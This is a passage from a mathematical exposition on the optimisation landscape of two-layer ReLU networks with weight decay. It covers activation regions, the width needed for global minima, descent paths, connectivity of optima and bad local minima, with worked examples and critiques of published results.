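With orthogonal inputs, all 2^n lists of active points are possible. A randomly chosen list includes every point of a class of size c with probability 2^(−c), so the probability that at least one of m neurons has such a list is at most m·2^(−c). A region needs a suitable neuron for both classes, so the larger class gives the stricter limit. If n* is its size, at most a share

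m·2^(−n*)

of the regions has a global minimum in its closure. Since n* is at least n/2, the width must grow exponentially with n.

With 20 points in each class and 1,000 neurons, the bound on the share of regions that qualify is 1,000/2^20, or about 0.1%. The true share is about one in 4.4 million, because a region needs both neurons, each with the right output sign. For 95% of regions to qualify, the width must be about 7.7 million.

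The general bound from the coupon argument gives a width of about 15 trillion for these 40 points. It is loose here because the argument requires particular patterns, while any of 2^20 patterns works for each of the two neurons. But a bound that holds for all labels cannot be much smaller. If 39 of the 40 labels are positive, one neuron must be active on all 39 of those points, and 95% of regions qualify only at a width of about 3.3 trillion.

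All 2^n regions are cones of the same shape and size, because reflecting the space of input weights along one data point switches that point between active and inactive and leaves the others unchanged. Drawing Gaussian weights therefore amounts to choosing a region uniformly, so region size does not affect this result.

### The condition on the penalty

Theorem 3 assumes 0 < λ ≤ λ*, where λ* is the smaller of the two classes' values of Y. For points of other lengths, each label is multiplied by the length of its point. In the solution above, a class's neuron vanishes when β reaches the Y of that class. Since β = nλ, the condition should be β < λ*, or equivalently nλ < λ*.

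The last step of the proof agrees with this. It grows a missing neuron from zero and finds that the loss changes, to leading order, by

−(2/n)ε²‖D‖³ + 2λε²‖D‖²

where ε is a small number and D is the sum of y_k x_k over the class. This is negative only if nλ < ‖D‖, and ‖D‖ is the Y of the class.

The theorem holds with the corrected condition but not with the printed one. With 20 labels of 1 and 20 of −1, λ* is about 4.47, so the printed condition allows any λ up to about 4.47. But from λ ≈ 0.112 upwards, the best network is the zero network, which lies in the closure of every region. The share of regions with a global minimum is then 100%, not 0.1%.

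### Why training cannot repair the patterns

On most data, a network that starts in a poor region can move to a better one as its neurons change their patterns. With orthogonal inputs, gradient flow cannot do this. While a neuron is inactive on x_k, that point has no effect on its weights, and the other points push them only in directions orthogonal to x_k. Only weight decay changes the dot product:

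d(w·x_k)/dt = −β w·x_k

So w·x_k shrinks in proportion to e^(−βt) but stays negative at every finite time, and the neuron never becomes active on x_k.

An active neuron's dot product with a data point can fall to zero but also cannot become negative. Under the same equation, a negative dot product was more negative at every earlier time, so it cannot have started at zero or above.

Training can therefore reach a global minimum only if, at the start, some neuron is active on all the positively labelled points and some neuron is active on all the negatively labelled ones. If the starting input weights are equally likely to point in any direction, as with Gaussian weights, every list is equally likely, and the probability that such neurons exist is again at most m·2^(−n*). The size of the starting weights does not matter. This part of the argument leaves out the sign of the output weight, because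 an output weight that starts smaller than the norm of the input weights can change sign during training.

For the 40 points above, at least 99.9% of training runs with 1,000 neurons miss the global minimum. Even a 50% chance of reaching it requires at least 524,288 neurons.

The theorem is about gradient flow, but the same obstacle exists for gradient descent with step size η below 1/β. Each step multiplies a negative dot product by 1 − ηβ, so it stays negative. Using random minibatches does not help either, because an inactive point contributes nothing to the gradient.

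### Bad minima in nearly every region

Boursier and colleagues repeated their region-sampling experiment with random orthogonal unit vectors as inputs and labels from the same kind of ten-neuron teacher network. The share of regions with a global minimum again rose around the width q, the number of neuron patterns. But nearly every region without a global minimum had a bad local minimum, whereas for Gaussian data at most about 10% of regions had one.

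The solution above predicts this. At the best point of any region, each neuron is either active on a data point or has that point exactly on its boundary. If the slope of the ReLU at the boundary counts as 0, the gradient of the full loss is zero, so the best point of every region is stationary and passes the experiment's test for bad minima.

However, most of these points are not local minima of the full loss. In the earlier example with the orthogonal points (1, 0) and (0, 1), turning the stationary neuron slightly towards the point on its boundary lowers the loss. This also works whenever a non-zero neuron with positive output weight has a positively labelled point on its boundary, and the proof of Theorem 3 uses this step. A bad local minimum requires all neurons to be non-zero with output weights of the same sign, so that no small step can produce a neuron for the other class.

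Gradient flow still ends at the stationary points that are not minima. The neuron approaches its boundary from the inactive side, where the gradient does not reflect the lower loss on the other side. Late in training, its dot product with the input is only slightly negative, so a small random change to the weights themselves could move the neuron across.

### The same data without weight decay

Without weight decay, any network that fits the data exactly is a global minimum. *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach, 2025) proves that gradient flow fits n orthogonal data points with probability at least 1 − ε if the width is at least 4 ln(n/ε). For 40 points and ε = 0.05, that is 27 neurons.

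The proof only needs each data point to have a neuron that starts active on it and has an output weight of the same sign as its label. A random neuron meets this condition for a given point with probability 1/4, and one neuron can meet it for many points. If the output weights start at least as large in magnitude as the norms of the input weights, their signs never change, and each point has a suitable neuron that stays active on it throughout training. The result holds for starting weights of any size. Dana and colleagues also guarantee it for random, nearly orthogonal inputs when the dimension is at least of order n². The result does not bound the size of the final weights.

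Finding the exact fit with the smallest weights is as hard as finding the global minimum with weight decay. Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (*Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks*, 2022) proved that gradient flow from very small weights converges to that fit if one neuron of each output sign starts active on every input in its class. They note that this condition is also necessary and requires a width exponential in n. When the condition holds, training first fits the class with the larger Y, stays near a saddle for a long time, and then fits the other class.

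In *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026) analyzed training at widths between about log n and 2^(n/2), again starting from very small weights. Training moves from one saddle to the next. At each move, one neuron grows from near zero and fits every point in its class that activates it and that no earlier neuron has fitted. In their run with six neurons and 64 points, the loss stayed level for long periods and dropped at the times their algorithm predicted.

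Each new neuron fits about half of the remaining points in its class, so about log n neurons fit nearly all the points. If a class has c points with labels of equal size, the neurons' product vectors have lengths proportional to √(c/2), √(c/4), √(c/8) and so on. These add up to about 2.4√c, compared with √c for one neuron shared by the whole class. Town and colleagues prove an upper bound of the same form. For labels of 1 and −1, with high probability, the sum of the squared weights is at most five times the minimum when both classes are large and the width is not too large.

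Their theorem has no weight decay, but it implies a bound on the loss with weight decay. When a network fits the data exactly, its loss is just the penalty, which for small β is at most about five times the minimum loss. If weight decay is switched on at that point, gradient flow can only lower the loss. On orthogonal data, a narrow network can therefore come within a constant factor of the minimum, although reaching it takes exponential width.

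### Worst case and typical data

Boursier and colleagues describe orthogonal inputs as a worst case for the landscape. These inputs are a worst case because neurons cannot change their activation patterns and one neuron must be active on an entire class. Neither condition needs to hold for other data.

Theorem 3 also applies only when n is at most d. It shows that the 2^n in the sufficient width min(n^d, 2^n) is close to necessary for some labels, but it gives no lower bound for many points in a few dimensions, where n^d is the smaller term. For that case, the evidence is the Gaussian experiment, which supports the count of regions with a global minimum but does not show whether training on such data needs the same width.

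The √(log n) guarantee from the previous section covers only Gaussian data. *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time* suggests that its method might extend to random orthogonal matrices, but does not carry out the extension. For real data sets, no matching lower bound on the width or comparable guarantee for narrow networks is known.

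## Descent paths, zero neurons and the traps that remain

With orthogonal inputs, very few activation regions have a global minimum in their closure unless the network is exponentially wide. But a descent path can cross between regions. From width n + 1 upwards, every network has a descent path to a global minimum. These paths pass through networks with a zero neuron, which can grow in any direction and with either output sign.

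### A local minimum with a zero neuron is global

*Global Optimality in Tensor Factorization, Deep Learning, and Beyond* (Haeffele and Vidal, 2015) shows that a local minimum is global if at least one of its neurons is zero. The proof is short for the loss studied here.

Let z_k = y_k − ŷ_k be the errors at the local minimum. (For another differentiable convex loss, z_k is minus the derivative of ℓ with respect to the prediction at x_k.) Take any vector u of length 1, and give the zero neuron input weights δu and output weight δ or −δ. The prediction at x_k changes by ±δ² max(0, u·x_k), so the loss changes by

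δ²(β ∓ Σ_k z_k max(0, u·x_k)) + ½δ⁴ Σ_k max(0, u·x_k)²

When δ is small, the δ⁴ term is negligible. At a local minimum the change cannot be negative, so

|Σ_k z_k max(0, u·x_k)| ≤ β for every u of length 1

For the other neurons we use stationarity. The derivative of the loss with respect to each output weight is zero, so Σ_k z_k max(0, w_i·x_k) = βa_i. Multiplying by a_i and adding over the neurons gives

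Σ_k z_k ŷ_k = β Σ_i a_i² = W

Here W is the weight decay penalty of the whole network, because all neurons at a local minimum are balanced.

Let ŷ'_k and W' be the predictions and penalty of any other network, of any width. Applying the inequality to each neuron's direction gives Σ_k z_k ŷ'_k ≤ W'. As in the proof for the restricted program, convexity then implies that the error falls by at most W' − W, the increase in the penalty, so the other network's loss is no lower.

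The inequality for all u is the condition that certifies a global minimum in the duality argument. It can fail at a general stationary point, because stationarity gives conditions only in the directions of the existing neurons. A zero neuron can grow in any direction, so a local minimum that has one must satisfy the inequality for all u.

In the two-point example, the network with one right neuron of product vector 1.9 and one zero neuron is a saddle where the inequality fails. Its errors are 1 at x = −1 and 0.1 at x = 1. The sum in the inequality is 0.1 for u = 1, which equals β, but 1 for u = −1, which exceeds β. Turning the zero neuron into a left neuron with w = −δ and a = δ changes the loss by −0.9δ² + ½δ⁴. This change is most negative at δ² = 0.9, where the loss reaches its global minimum of 0.29.

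Gradient descent does not move in this direction if the neuron is exactly zero. The derivative with respect to w has a factor of a, and the derivative with respect to a is zero when w is zero, so both are zero. The loss falls only when w and a grow together, and then only in proportion to δ².

The same test works for the network whose neurons are all zero. Its errors are the labels, so it is a global minimum if |Σ_k y_k max(0, u·x_k)| ≤ β for every u, and a saddle otherwise. In the two-point example the two sums are 1 and 2, so the zero network is a global minimum exactly when β is at least 2.

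Adding a zero neuron to a network that has none also tests whether a wider network could have a lower loss. If a local minimum is still a local minimum after the addition, no network of any width has a lower loss; otherwise, a wider network does. In the two-point example, the best one-neuron network has loss 0.695 and is a global minimum at width one, but it stops being a local minimum when a zero neuron is added.

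The test requires checking the inequality for infinitely many directions u. Wang and colleagues reduce this to one convex problem per neuron pattern. Within a pattern the sum is linear in u, so its maximum over the allowed vectors of length at most 1 is easy to compute. For data of fixed dimension, the number of patterns is polynomial in n, and so is the time for the whole check. The check is much harder in high dimensions, and Haeffele and Vidal say it is often the limiting factor in applying their results.

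### Why the penalty has to match the neuron

The proof requires a neuron's output and its penalty to grow at the same rate as its weights are scaled up. Multiplying all the weights of a ReLU neuron by δ multiplies both by δ². Haeffele and Vidal prove their results for any sum of components with the same structure and this property, including matrix factorisations and sums of parallel deep ReLU networks.

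A zero neuron can be stuck at a bad point if, for small weights, the penalty shrinks more slowly than the neuron's output. If the penalty were ‖w‖ + |a|, a neuron of size δ would increase the penalty in proportion to δ but change the predictions only in proportion to δ². The zero network would then be a local minimum for any data. Ordinary weight decay has the same effect on parallel networks with two hidden layers, whose outputs grow like δ³. When Kim and colleagues extend their description of the optimal networks to this parallel design, they penalise the cubes of the weight norms, which also grow like δ³, instead of the squares.

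### A descent path from every network

Wang and colleagues construct an explicit descent path for any starting network whose width m is at least n + 1 + m*, where m* is the number of non-zero neurons in the smallest optimal network.

The path first balances every neuron, which never raises the loss. It then removes all but at most n + 1 neurons at constant loss. By Carathéodory's theorem, the product vectors can be given new lengths, at most n + 1 of them non-zero, that keep the predictions and the total penalty the same. The path moves every length in a straight line from its old value to its new one. No neuron changes direction, so the predictions and the penalty stay constant throughout.

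At least m* neurons are now zero, so an optimal network with m* non-zero neurons can be reordered to put those neurons in the positions of zero neurons. As t goes from 0 to 1, the path multiplies the weights of the old neurons by √(1 − t) and sets the new neurons to √t times their optimal weights. The product vectors scale by 1 − t and t, so the predictions are (1 − t)ŷ + tŷ* and the penalty is (1 − t)W + tW*. The loss is therefore convex in t. Its minimum is at t = 1, so it never increases along the path.

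In the two-point example, n + 1 + m* is 5. Suppose five right neurons each have product vector 0.38, which gives a loss of 0.695. We move all the length into the first neuron, leaving four zero neurons. We then fade out the first neuron while fading in the optimal right and left neurons in the second and third positions. The prediction at x = 1 stays at 1.9, the prediction at x = −1 rises from 0 to 0.9, and the loss falls from 0.695 to 0.29.

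Wang and colleagues call n + 1 + m* a critical threshold, but it is only sufficient. Kim and colleagues cite a result by Vidal and others that width n + 1 is enough. The zero-neuron test shows why. Gradient flow from any starting point leads to a stationary point. If all n + 1 or more neurons there are non-zero, their predictions on the n data points are linearly dependent. Because the point is stationary, this dependence lets us shift length between neurons without changing the loss until one reaches zero.

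The shift changes neither the errors nor the penalty, so the identity Σ_k z_k ŷ_k = W still holds. If the inequality also holds for every u, the network is a global minimum. Otherwise, growing the zero neuron in some direction lowers the loss, and we follow gradient flow again from there. Each round ends at a stationary point with lower loss than the last. Since the loss takes only finitely many values at stationary points, the process ends at a global minimum. *Global Optimality in Neural Network Training* (Haeffele and Vidal, 2017) gives conditions for a similar local descent from any starting point, for networks with one hidden layer and for networks made of deep subnetworks in parallel.

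Therefore, at width n + 1 or more, every strict local minimum is global and there are no bad basins (flat sets with higher loss all around). This width depends only on the number of data points, n, although Boursier and colleagues describe the width needed for such results as non-explicit.

This width is far smaller than the width that makes most regions good. For 16 data points in 8 dimensions, 17 neurons are enough for descent paths, while the coupon argument gives 382,006 neurons for 95% of regions to be good. The existence of a descent path also guarantees little about training. For the 40 orthogonal points with 20 labels of each sign, every network of width 41 has a descent path, but gradient flow needs at least 524,288 neurons for a 50% chance of reaching a global minimum.

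Strict bad minima can exist at widths below n + 1. In the two-point example at width one, a left neuron with product vector −0.9 is a strict local minimum with loss 2.095, while a right neuron reaches a loss of 0.695. At width two, every network in this example has a descent path, so a width of n + 1 = 3 is not always necessary.

### How the global minima become connected

The same operations connect the global minima to one another. With the squared error, all optimal networks have the same predictions ŷ* and errors z, and their non-zero neurons can point only in directions u where |Σ_k z_k max(0, u·x_k)| = β. Each pattern has at most one such direction. Up to splitting and reordering neurons, a global minimum is therefore a choice of one non-negative length per direction such that the neurons' contributions add up to ŷ*.

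Kim and colleagues use the fact that these choices form a polytope, a bounded shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. If the width were unlimited, one could move in a straight line between any two points. A network of width m can use only the points with at most m non-zero lengths, and those points can form separate pieces.

Two widths determine how the pieces join. One is m*, the smallest number of non-zero lengths at any point of the polytope. The other is M*, the largest number of non-zero lengths at a corner. Equivalently, M* is the size of the largest optimal network in which the neurons' predictions on the data are linearly independent. Kim and colleagues call the result the "staircase of connectivity":

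| Width m | Set of global minima |
|---|---|
| m* | Finitely many isolated points |
| m* + 1 or more | Some global minima have a path between them |
| M* | At least one isolated point remains |
| M* + 1 or more | No isolated points, and a path joins each global minimum to its reorderings |
| min(m* + M*, n + 1) or more | One connected set |

Their example has two points, x = −√3 and x = √3, both with label 1, a bias, and β = 0.1. The optimal prediction is 0.95 at both points. One neuron that outputs 0.95 everywhere can produce it, with a product vector of length 0.95. Two neurons, each active on a different point, can also produce it, with product vectors of length 0.475 each. Both networks and every mixture of them have a loss of 0.0975, but a mixture needs three neurons. Here m* is 1 and M* is 2.

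At width one, the constant neuron is the only global minimum. At width two, splitting this neuron between the two positions gives a curve of global minima. The network with one neuron for each data point is also a global minimum, but it has no spare neuron, so it and its reordering are two isolated points. At width three, networks can mix the constant neuron with this pair, and the whole set of global minima is connected. Networks in this set make different predictions between the data points. At x = 0, the constant neuron predicts 0.95, while the pair predicts 0.475.

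The four points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), all with label 1, illustrate a different step of the staircase. With β = 0.1, there are two optimal two-neuron networks, which use different diagonal directions, and both m* and M* are 2. At width two, the global minima are four isolated points, since the neurons of each network can be ordered in two ways. At width three, a spare neuron connects the two orderings of each network into a loop, but the two loops are not connected to each other because any mixture of the two networks needs four neurons. At width four, the weights of one network can shrink to zero while those of the other grow from zero, so the set of global minima is connected.

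The sum m* + M* in the last row of the table comes from a similar fade. The first step moves an optimal network, at constant loss, to one whose non-zero neurons have linearly independent predictions. There are at most M* of these neurons, so at width m* + M* at least m* neurons are zero, which is enough to fade in a smallest optimal network. When n + 1 is smaller than m* + M*, proving the result at width n + 1 takes a longer argument.

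Kim and colleagues show that at width n + 1 or more, every network has a path of non-increasing loss to every global minimum. It follows that for every c, the set of networks with loss at most c is connected. For networks with o outputs, the corresponding width is n·o + 1.

### Bad local minima at every width

Flat bad local minima still exist, however wide the network is. They can be built from a bad local minimum of a smaller network in which no neuron is zero and no data point lies on a neuron's boundary. Splitting its neurons until there are m of them, all non-zero, does not change the loss. A small enough change of the weights then keeps every neuron's activation pattern. Among such changes, the lowest loss is the same as in the smaller network, because extra neurons with the same pattern never help. The split network is therefore a local minimum. It is flat because shifting length between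 the pieces of a neuron leaves the loss unchanged.

In the two-point example, suppose all m neurons are on the right with positive output weights, and their product vectors add up to 1.9. As long as every w_i stays positive, the network predicts 0 at x = −1, so its loss cannot fall below its current value of 0.5 + 0.195 = 0.695. This is true however large m is, while the global minimum is 0.29.

Kim and colleagues mention in passing, citing Haeffele and Vidal's 2017 paper, that all local minima are global when m is at least n + 1. The example contradicts this at width three, where n + 1 = 3 and three right neurons form a bad local minimum. The claim is missing the condition that one neuron is zero.

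Wang and colleagues show that if a merged network is a local minimum, so are its split versions. This result cannot produce a bad minimum by splitting. Merging two neurons always leaves a zero neuron, so by the zero-neuron test the merged network can be a local minimum only if it is global. The argument above avoids this problem because it starts from a narrower network, which has no spare neuron.

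Bad minima of this sort exist for a large class of data sets. If the best network among those without negative output weights is not the zero network, it can be split into m non-zero neurons, all with positive output weights. A small change keeps these weights positive, so it cannot lower the loss. If the best network overall has a lower loss, the split network is therefore a bad local minimum, whether or not data points lie on a boundary.

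The loss at a bad local minimum can be much higher than the global minimum. For 40 orthogonal points of length 1, with 20 labels of 1 and 20 of −1, and β = 0.1, the best network without negative output weights fits the positive class with a loss of 0.442 and predicts zero on the other class, which adds 10. Every width has such a local minimum with loss 10.442, while the global minimum is 0.884.

### The way out of a flat minimum

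The descent path from such a minimum starts with a level stretch. For example, the two-point network can have three right neurons, each with product vector 1.9/3 ≈ 0.633. As the third neuron shrinks to zero and the other two grow to 0.95 each, the loss stays at 0.695 and the gradient stays zero. The network is then at a saddle point. The third neuron can now grow to the left until its product vector is −0.9, which lowers the loss to 0.29.

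The level stretch becomes shorter as the network gets wider, because each neuron has a smaller share of the total length. The straight-line distance from a network of equal neurons to the nearest network with one zero neuron and the others equal is about 1.5 at width two and about 0.2 at width 100. But the loss doesn't slope toward that network at any width, so gradient descent without noise stays where it started.

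### How rare the true traps are

Every region without a global minimum in its closure has a bad regional minimum, but that point is usually a saddle of the full loss. By the zero-neuron test, it can be a local minimum of the full loss only if all its neurons are non-zero. A single neuron with a pattern that is useless in that region rules this out, because that neuron is zero at the regional minimum.

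In the two-point example, both labels are positive, so the best point of a region sets every neuron with a negative output weight to zero. If the region has positive neurons on both sides, its closure contains a global minimum. Therefore only two of the 4^m regions contain a true bad local minimum: the one where all m neurons are right positive and the one where all are left positive. At width two, 14 of the 16 regions lack a global minimum, and 12 of these have only saddles as their best points. At width ten, about 117,000 of the roughly one million regions lack a global minimum, but still only two contain a true bad local minimum.

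Boursier and colleagues make the same distinction for networks trained from very small initial weights. They note that such a network is a local minimum only if it has no zero neuron, and that the probability of having none falls exponentially with the width.

Boursier and colleagues had to change the wording of their abstract because flat minima remain. The first version described the landscape at large widths as "free of spurious local minima", but the two-point example is a counterexample at every width.

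The revised phrase, "a negligible fraction of local minima", is accurate only if one counts regions. The set of bad local minima can have a higher dimension than the set of global minima. In the two-point example, the global minima form a set of dimension m − 2. The bad minima with all neurons on the right have one fixed total length instead of two, so they form a set of dimension m − 1. At width two, there are two global minima, and the bad local minima form two curves.

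## Which assumptions the argument uses, and what happens without them

The lemma behind Theorem 1 assumes weight decay on both layers, ReLU neurons, a convex loss, a single output, one hidden layer and a finite data set. The proof uses each assumption in a particular step, but a few are stronger than necessary.

### Regions without weight decay

Without weight decay, a neuron can get stuck with an output weight of zero and non-zero input weights. For example, suppose the data are the points (1, 0) with label 1 and (0, 1) with label −1, and consider a region of width two in which both neurons are active on both points, one with positive and one with negative output weight. The closure of this region contains an exact fit, with product vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the neurons instead have input weights (1, 2) and (2, 1) and both output weights are zero, the error is 1. Moving either output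 weight a small amount ε in its permitted direction raises the error to about 1 + ε, and slightly turning the input weights doesn't change this. The network is therefore a bad regional minimum, even though the region's closure contains a global minimum. With any positive β the network would not be a minimum, because shrinking the input weights would lower the loss.

Karhadkar and colleagues exclude zero output weights and use a proof based on rank. Inside a region, the derivative of the prediction at x_k with respect to w_i is a_i x_k if neuron i is active on x_k, and zero otherwise. These derivatives form a table with one row per data point and one column per input weight. At a stationary point, the rows add up to zero when each is multiplied by the error at its data point. If the rows are linearly independent, all the errors must be zero, so the network fits the data exactly. The table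 has md columns, so its n rows can be independent only if m is at least n/d. They use a theorem on random matrices of zeros and ones to show that a width of this order, subject to a logarithmic minimum, is enough for most activation patterns.

The rank condition is easy to check when the data points are linearly independent, which requires d ≥ n. The rows are then independent exactly when every data point activates at least one neuron. A given point activates no neuron in a share 2^(−m) of the regions, so at most a share n·2^(−m) of the regions fail. For 40 points, ten neurons leave at most 4% of regions with a bad differentiable minimum. (The printed condition has the logarithm of n/(εd), which stays constant if n and d grow together. By the calculation above, the width has to grow with log n.)

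The 40 orthogonal points from earlier, with 20 labels of each sign, show why the penalty raises the required width so much. With 24 neurons, at least 95% of regions contain an exact fit, because many combinations of patterns allow one. The exact fit with the smallest weights needs two neurons, each active on every point of one class, so the network must have about 7.7 million neurons for at least 95% of regions to contain it.

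Boursier and colleagues describe this difference as n/d neurons without the penalty and min(n^d, 2^n) with it. These figures are not fully comparable, because the n/d theorem counts all 2^(nm) conceivable tables of active points, including those that no network can have. For 16 points in two dimensions, a neuron can have only 32 of the 65,536 conceivable lists of active points. At width eight, only about three in 10^27 tables are possible, so all of them could be among the theorem's exceptions. Karhadkar and colleagues cover the non-empty regions, those whose tables are possible, when d is at least n and when the inputs are one-dimensional, but leave the cases in between open. Their result on the volume of regions applies in any dimension.

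For one-dimensional inputs with a bias, weight decay adds almost nothing to the required width. Karhadkar and colleagues prove that, without weight decay, 2n ln(2n/ε) neurons of each output sign are enough for all but a fraction ε of non-empty regions to contain a global minimum. For five points and ε = 0.05, this gives 53 neurons of each sign, or 106 in total, compared with 96 from the coupon bound with weight decay.

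In the two-point example at width ten, only two of the roughly 117,000 regions that lack a global minimum contain a true bad local minimum, as the previous section showed. Without weight decay, all of them contain one, because a useless neuron no longer has to shrink to zero. For instance, it can stay at input weight 0 and output weight −1, where no small step makes its output weight positive. Weight decay would shrink that output weight to zero, and the neuron could then grow with an output weight of either sign.

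### Descent paths without weight decay

Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna (2018) prove in *Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes* that, without weight decay, every network has a descent path to a global minimum once m is at least n. This holds for any continuous activation, any convex loss and any number of outputs.

The path relies on the loss being convex in the output weights. Each neuron has a list of n outputs on the data. If the m lists already span everything that neurons can produce on these points, we can move the output weights in a straight line to their best values without ever raising the loss. Otherwise the m lists are linearly dependent, so we can shift output weight between neurons, keeping all predictions constant, until one neuron has output weight zero. Its input weights then have no effect on the predictions, and we can move them until the neuron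 produces a list outside the current span. Repeating this eventually gives lists that span everything.

With weight decay, the shift between neurons and the free movement of input weights would each change the penalty and could raise the loss, so the paths in the previous section could not use either.

Venturi and colleagues also point out that rescaling a ReLU neuron doesn't change the unpenalised loss, so that loss has no strict minima. The claim that no strict bad local minimum exists is therefore true of every ReLU network without weight decay, however narrow, and has no implications for training. Flat bad minima exist at every width, with or without weight decay.

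### Infinitely many data points

Some results concern the loss averaged over a continuous distribution of inputs. Two ReLU neurons then have the same pattern only if they point in the same direction, so merging neurons with equal patterns gains nothing. There are infinitely many patterns, and the bound n + 1 on the number of neurons an optimum needs is also infinite.

Venturi and colleagues show that without weight decay, for ReLU networks of any width with inputs of at least two dimensions, some data distribution produces a spurious valley. Along any path from part of this valley to a global minimum, the loss must rise by at least M, where M can be arbitrarily large. The valley contains an open set, so a random initialisation lands in it with positive probability. These distributions are worst cases. For a sufficiently regular target function, Venturi and colleagues prove that a randomly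 initialised network of width m very likely has a descent path to a loss that exceeds the best possible by an amount shrinking almost as fast as 1/m.

Bad local minima also occur for natural data. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2017) studies Gaussian inputs labeled by a teacher network with k neurons, whose weight vectors are orthogonal and have length 1. The student network has m neurons with output weights fixed at 1, so training changes only the input weights, and there is no weight decay. Safran and Shamir prove that bad local minima exist for every k from 6 to 20 when m = k, and for k = 8 and every k from 10 to 19 when m = k + 1.

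Their proof is computer-assisted. They ran gradient descent until the gradient was almost zero, then used arithmetic with guaranteed precision to check that the loss curves upwards in every direction and to bound its third derivatives. A Taylor expansion then shows that a true local minimum lies very close by, with a loss well above zero. In the example with six neurons, the loss is 0.025. Five student neurons each almost match a different teacher neuron, with a component of 0.99 along it. The sixth points away from the remaining teacher neuron, with a component of −0.60 along it, and the other five compensate by each having a component of 0.31 along that same teacher neuron.

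In *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) show that this structure is typical. They express the loss exactly in terms of the overlaps between student and teacher neurons, and group its minima by the number of student neurons that point away from the teacher. The aligned neurons compensate for the error, which keeps the others from turning around. The final losses of training runs cluster at the levels this theory predicts.

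Both papers report how often random starts reach the global minimum for a teacher with 17 neurons:

| Student width | 17 | 18 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safran and Shamir, 1,000 runs | about 10% | about 77% | 100% |
| Huang and colleagues, 10,000 runs | 13% | 59% | 99.6% |
| Huang and colleagues, output weights also trained | 13% | 68% | 99.5% |

One or two spare neurons therefore help a great deal. With one spare neuron, no run by Huang and colleagues ended with exactly one neuron pointing the wrong way, but families of minima with two or more such neurons persisted. These minima are new in the wider network and can't be obtained by adding a zero neuron to a minimum of the narrower one. The exact success rates are uncertain because the reported figures conflict. Huang and colleagues write that nearly all runs succeed with one spare neuron, but their table has 59%. For two spare neurons,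 a second table gives 77.5% instead of 99.6%.

### A penalty on only one layer

If weight decay applies only to the input weights, no global minimum exists for most data. Rescaling every neuron by a factor c, as described earlier, divides the whole penalty by c², so the penalty approaches zero as c grows. It equals zero only if all input weights are zero, and then the network predicts zero everywhere. In the two-point example, the loss can get arbitrarily close to 0 but never reaches it. The only local minima are networks whose input weights are all zero and whose output weights are all negative, and their loss is 2.5.

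The argument still works if the two layers have different weight decay strengths, as long as both are positive. With β₁ on the input weights and β₂ on the output weights, the smallest penalty a neuron can reach by rescaling is √(β₁β₂) ‖w‖|a|, so the network behaves as if both layers had weight decay √(β₁β₂).

Fixing the output weights at 1 or −1 (Safran and Shamir fix them at 1) and penalising the input weights changes the optimisation problem. Splitting a neuron into k equal parts then leaves the predictions unchanged but divides its penalty by k, because the penalty depends on the squared length of the input weight vector. Adding neurons can therefore always lower the objective further, so no finite number of neurons reaches the optimum.

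### Other activation functions

Rescaling works only if multiplying the activation's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. The absolute value has this property, and so does the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small slope instead of replacing them with zero. Within each region, every neuron is still linear at every data point, so merging, the convex problem and the lemma also apply to these activations. The number of patterns that matter can also fall. With the absolute value, a left neuron and a right neuron of equal length make the same predictions in the two-point example, so a region is good if at least one output weight is positive.

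The argument fails for the squared ReLU because multiplying a neuron's weights by c multiplies its output by c³ and its penalty by c². The zero network is therefore a local minimum for any data, as with the deeper networks in the previous section. An activation with kinks away from zero, such as a ReLU capped at 6, still divides the weights into finitely many regions, but multiplying a neuron's input weights by a positive constant and dividing its output weight by the same constant can change its output.

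Smooth activations, such as the sigmoid, don't divide the weight space into regions where a neuron's output is linear in its input weights, so there is no finite list of patterns to collect and no convex problem for each pattern. Without weight decay, the path result of Venturi and colleagues at width n still holds for smooth activations. They prove more for polynomial activations, because the functions that such neurons compute span a finite-dimensional space. With the activation z², squared error and one output, a width of 2d + 1 is enough for descent paths to exist on any data distribution, including continuous ones.

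### Biases

If the bias comes from an extra data coordinate equal to 1, weight decay penalizes it along with the other input weights. Many implementations leave the bias out of the penalty, which changes the problem.

A neuron with no input weights except a bias b outputs the constant ab. If b is not penalized, the neuron can use a tiny a and a huge b, so the constant adds almost nothing to the penalty. In the earlier example, where x = −√3 and x = √3 both have label 1 and β = 0.1, the lowest loss is 0.0975 when the bias is penalized. Without that penalty, the loss can come arbitrarily close to 0, but no network reaches 0. Adding an unpenalized constant to the network's output solves this problem because it replaces such neurons.

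If weight decay does not apply to the bias, the lemma about regions still holds. When a neuron's pattern includes both active and inactive points, its bias must be zero whenever its other input weights are zero, so the neuron can still grow from zero in the required direction. But the zero-neuron test fails. A neuron with a = 0, zero input weights and a bias of −5 is inactive on all the data. A small step cannot change that, and weight decay does not pull the bias back toward zero.

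The treatment of the bias also affects how many optimal networks there are. Kim and colleagues review earlier work on one-dimensional data in the limit of vanishing weight decay, which showed that only one function fits the data with the smallest weights if the bias is penalized and the network has a free linear term. They construct counterexamples to uniqueness for networks without the free linear term, for networks without a bias, and for data in more than one dimension. Without a penalty on the bias, there can be infinitely many optimal functions. If several networks are optimal, a region can be good even if it lacks the patterns required for the one we chose.

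### Convex loss and several outputs

Boursier and colleagues prove Theorem 1 for the squared error, but the lemma only needs a convex loss and the existence of a minimum. The loss could be the logistic loss, the hinge loss or the absolute error. Without the squared error, optimal networks may make different predictions. With the absolute error |ŷ − y| and β = 1, for instance, the error plus penalty for a left neuron in the two-point example is 1 at every length from 0 to 1, because lengthening the neuron raises the penalty by as much as it lowers the error.

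With a non-convex loss, even regions with all the required patterns can have bad minima. Suppose we cap the squared error at 1, a common way to limit the influence of outliers, so that each point has loss ½ min((ŷ − y)², 1). Predicting 0 for the label 2 gives a loss of ½, and small changes to the prediction don't affect the loss. Weight decay therefore makes the zero neuron a local minimum, although a right neuron of length 1.9 would bring the loss plus the weight decay penalty down to 0.195.

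With several outputs, each neuron has a vector of output weights instead of a single number, so its pattern can no longer include the sign of the output weight. The product vector becomes a rank-one matrix, w_i a_iᵀ. The sum of two such matrices usually has rank two, so two neurons that are active on the same points can't always be merged into one.

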